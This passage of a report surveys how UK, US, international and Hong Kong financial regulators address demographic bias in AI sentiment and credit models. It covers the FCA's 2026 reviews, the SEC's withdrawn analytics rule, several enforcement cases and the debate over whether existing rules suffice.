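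An executive therefore gets more protection from software that analyses her voice than from software that scores text differently when it contains the word "she", although either could rate her company lower because of her sex.

### The FCA's work in 2026

In January 2026, a House of Commons committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year. The FCA had already decided against special rules for AI, and firms had struggled to work out how existing rules applied, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

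The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published in July 2026, considers how AI could change the sector by 2030. Its seven recommendations include closer oversight of the financial system as a whole and monitoring of the move towards AI that acts on its own. The review also reports that one in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them.

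The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* does little to clarify how regulation applies to trading models. Its terms of reference exclude wholesale markets except where they are relevant to retail customers. The review left unchanged the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business.

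In October, the FCA followed up with examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Latham & Watkins identifies three main areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running. The first, which concerns customers, is the most relevant to demographic bias. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expect enforcement to follow.

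BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the examples do little to clarify what the FCA expects. In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for AI agents in finance and addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

All this work concerns AI in general or AI agents. The FCA's closest work on biased language seems to be its pilot study of word embeddings, which created no duties.

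### The SEC, IOSCO and Hong Kong

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics". It would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that they use with investors. For example, a broker would have had to fix an app whose algorithm promoted frequent trading because the broker earned more from it. In explaining the proposal, the SEC named large language models among the technologies the rule could cover.

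In June 2025, the SEC withdrew its proposed rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive data analytics. The rule would have done little about demographic bias, because a model can treat women worse without benefiting the firm. Existing duties still apply. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reminded them in 2024 that its rules cover generative AI and large language models like any other technology.

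IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, can't impose rules on firms, but its 2021 guidance recommends that regulators require firms to test AI before and during use and to have controls that keep data quality high enough to prevent bias. This is closer to a fairness standard for trading models than anything in MiFID II, though it doesn't specify which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. IOSCO's 2025 report, which includes the survey on sentiment analysis, describes how firms use AI and the risks involved but sets no new standard.

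Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission warned licensed firms in a November 2024 circular that language models can give inaccurate or biased answers. It classes using them to provide investment recommendations, advice or research to clients as high-risk. For these uses, firms must validate the model, have a person check its answers for accuracy, and test how robust the answers are to changes in the prompt.

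A test that varies the prompt could easily include changing "he" to "she", but the circular doesn't require that change. Its high-risk category covers what a firm gives its clients, so a fund that used the same model only for its own trades would face lighter requirements.

The table shows which technology each text addresses.

| Text | Technology addressed | Main use covered |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, Equality Act, Consumer Duty | None in particular | Lending; the UK rules also cover advice |
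| EU AI Act | AI in general, including general-purpose models | Personal credit, not trading |
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | Algorithms, without specific rules on AI | Trading |
| ESMA's 2026 briefing | Algorithms, with a discussion of AI | Trading |
| Mills Review and the FCA's later findings | AI in general | Mainly retail services |
| SEC proposal (withdrawn) | Predictive technology, including language models | Dealings with investors |
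| IOSCO's 2021 guidance | AI and machine learning in general | Trading, advice and asset management |
| IOSCO's 2025 report | AI in general; its survey names sentiment analysis | Capital markets |
| Hong Kong circular | Generative language models | Mainly services to clients |

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have brought a public case over demographic bias in a financial sentiment model. The nearest cases about discrimination concern lending.

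In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that the company's automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The case shows that a state can pursue such claims even when the federal government has stopped.

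In an older Finnish case, from 2018, a tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi, whose statistical scoring gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The case is closer to a counterfactual pair because the lender had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who would have got it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal banned the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000.

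Cases about investment models have involved false claims or weak controls. In 2024, the SEC fined two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misleading statements about their use of AI. In January 2025, the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties after it was slow to fix known weaknesses that had let an employee make unauthorised changes to its trading models. Two Sigma also repaid clients $165 million. The SEC acted on behalf of these clients, not the companies whose shares the firm traded.

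### Whether the existing rules are enough

The FCA argues that broad principles adapt better than detailed rules to a technology that changes every few months. For example, a rule written around word embeddings would already be out of date, while a duty to deliver good outcomes applies equally to GPT-4 and its successors. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found the UK's framework a credible foundation.

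Critics reply that a principle doesn't help a firm much if the firm can't tell how to follow it. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, points out that the main UK guidance for banks on managing model risk predates the wide use of generative AI. The Mills Review accepts part of the criticism. According to Kirk and colleagues, it concludes that regulators can't keep supervising firms one by one when many of them depend on the same AI systems.

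The existing UK rules on lending look adequate as written, and detecting a breach is the harder problem. An applicant sees only her own result, so she can't know whether the same application from a man would have succeeded. Regulators could do more by testing lenders' models than by writing another ban on discrimination. In the United States, the CFPB's change has reopened the question of what the law forbids.

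Trading rules don't require anyone to check whether a sentiment model reacts to an executive's sex or race. There is a reasonable case for leaving the rules as they are. Nobody has shown that such a reaction has moved a share price, investors have always been free to choose shares for bad reasons, and letting companies sue over sentiment scores would invite claims from companies whose share prices had fallen.

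The case for acting is that the people affected can't see the scores, and competition may not remove a bias that predicts other investors' behaviour. Supervisors could add a counterfactual test to the annual review that MiFID II already requires, without creating a new right to sue. A fund that scores thousands of stories a day could rerun 1,000 of them with the pronouns changed at very little cost. Nationality would be harder to test because it is sometimes relevant to a company's results.
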